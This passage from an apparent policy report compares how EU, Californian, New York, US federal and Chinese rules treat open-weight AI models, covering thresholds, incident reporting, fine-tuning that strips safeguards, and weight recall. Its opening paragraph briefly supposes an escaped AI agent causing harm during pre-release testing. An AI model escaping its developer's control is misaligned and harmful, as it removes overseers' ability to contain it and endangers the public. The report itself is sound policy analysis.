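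The exemption seems easier to defend for a model that no customer has used than for one already on sale. Its scope will also matter for open weights, because if it covers all testing before release, the law won't apply while a developer removes a model's refusals and tries to make it more dangerous. A thief or an escaped agent could cause harm during that testing, even if the developer later decided not to publish the weights.

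### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the earlier estimate, training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations as SB 53's threshold.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations can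 cost up to $1 million each.

Publishing weights counts as a release under SB 53, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The security requirement covers only unreleased weights, so here too it ends with publication. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 has no general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk. A developer can choose a permissive framework, but it breaks the law if it ignores that framework or misleads the public about the risk.

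New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

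Neither law requires an open-weight developer to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Both laws can still help outsiders judge a release, because a developer must publicly commit to a procedure and can be fined for ignoring it.

### Federal action and proposals

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

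Federal policy on open weights has been mostly permissive. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA proposed that officials collect evidence about the risks, compare it with preset thresholds, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had commissioned the report, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish weights. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models provide some of the monitoring the NTIA wanted, but the government has not adopted any threshold for restricting access.

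The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were more forceful, but they worked only because Anthropic could switch the models off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the controls would have had little effect on people who already had copies.

The Republican chairs of two House committees have focused on the companies that use open-weight models. In a report of 20 November 2026, they called American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models a security risk that would take years to reverse. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). These nonbinding recommendations would, if adopted, reduce dependence on Chinese developers but wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading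 the weights.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI developers be subject to mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Blocking a training run would work equally well for either release method, because the model would never exist. For open weights, outside testing would help most if it had to finish before publication.

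Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Anthropic could benefit, because it can afford compliance staff and sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. But Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier developers and would restrict Anthropic too. How much the proposals hurt smaller rivals would depend on where Congress set the threshold and whether open-weight developers could pass the tests without the safeguards available on an API.

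### China's rules for services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. A company with a public chatbot that could influence public opinion must do a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It is also responsible for what the chatbot produces, including political content that the government forbids.

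It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as providing a service under China's Interim Measures. DeepSeek and its main Chinese rivals also run public chatbots, so the rules cover them as service providers. A Chinese company that builds a public service on somebody else's open weights has the same duties. But the assessment covers the service and its outputs, and the Interim Measures don't require a developer to test how dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning.

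Since September 2025, China has also required services to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the labels out. DeepSeek's own policy goes beyond these rules by limiting the publication of dangerous models, but the company can change it.

### Questions the laws leave open

None of these laws specifies how much tampering an open-weight model has to withstand. "Sufficiently robust" could mean that a protection survives $50 of fine-tuning or the seven-figure attack that OpenAI simulated, which almost no current protection would survive. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Until the Court rules or the Commission decides a case, developers have to guess how much robustness the Act requires.

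It is also unclear what a developer would have to do if the Commission ordered it to recall published weights. Asking the main hosting sites to remove the file might be enough, since nobody can do much more. A regulator could also conclude that a developer who knew recall would be impossible should have required stronger evidence before publishing. That conclusion would fit the Code's emphasis on the release method, but no public decision has addressed it yet.

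Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models grants no rights to people or companies based in the EU. This may keep law-abiding European businesses from using the models, and might support a claim that Meta never placed them on the EU market. But it does not stop a European attacker from downloading a copy elsewhere.
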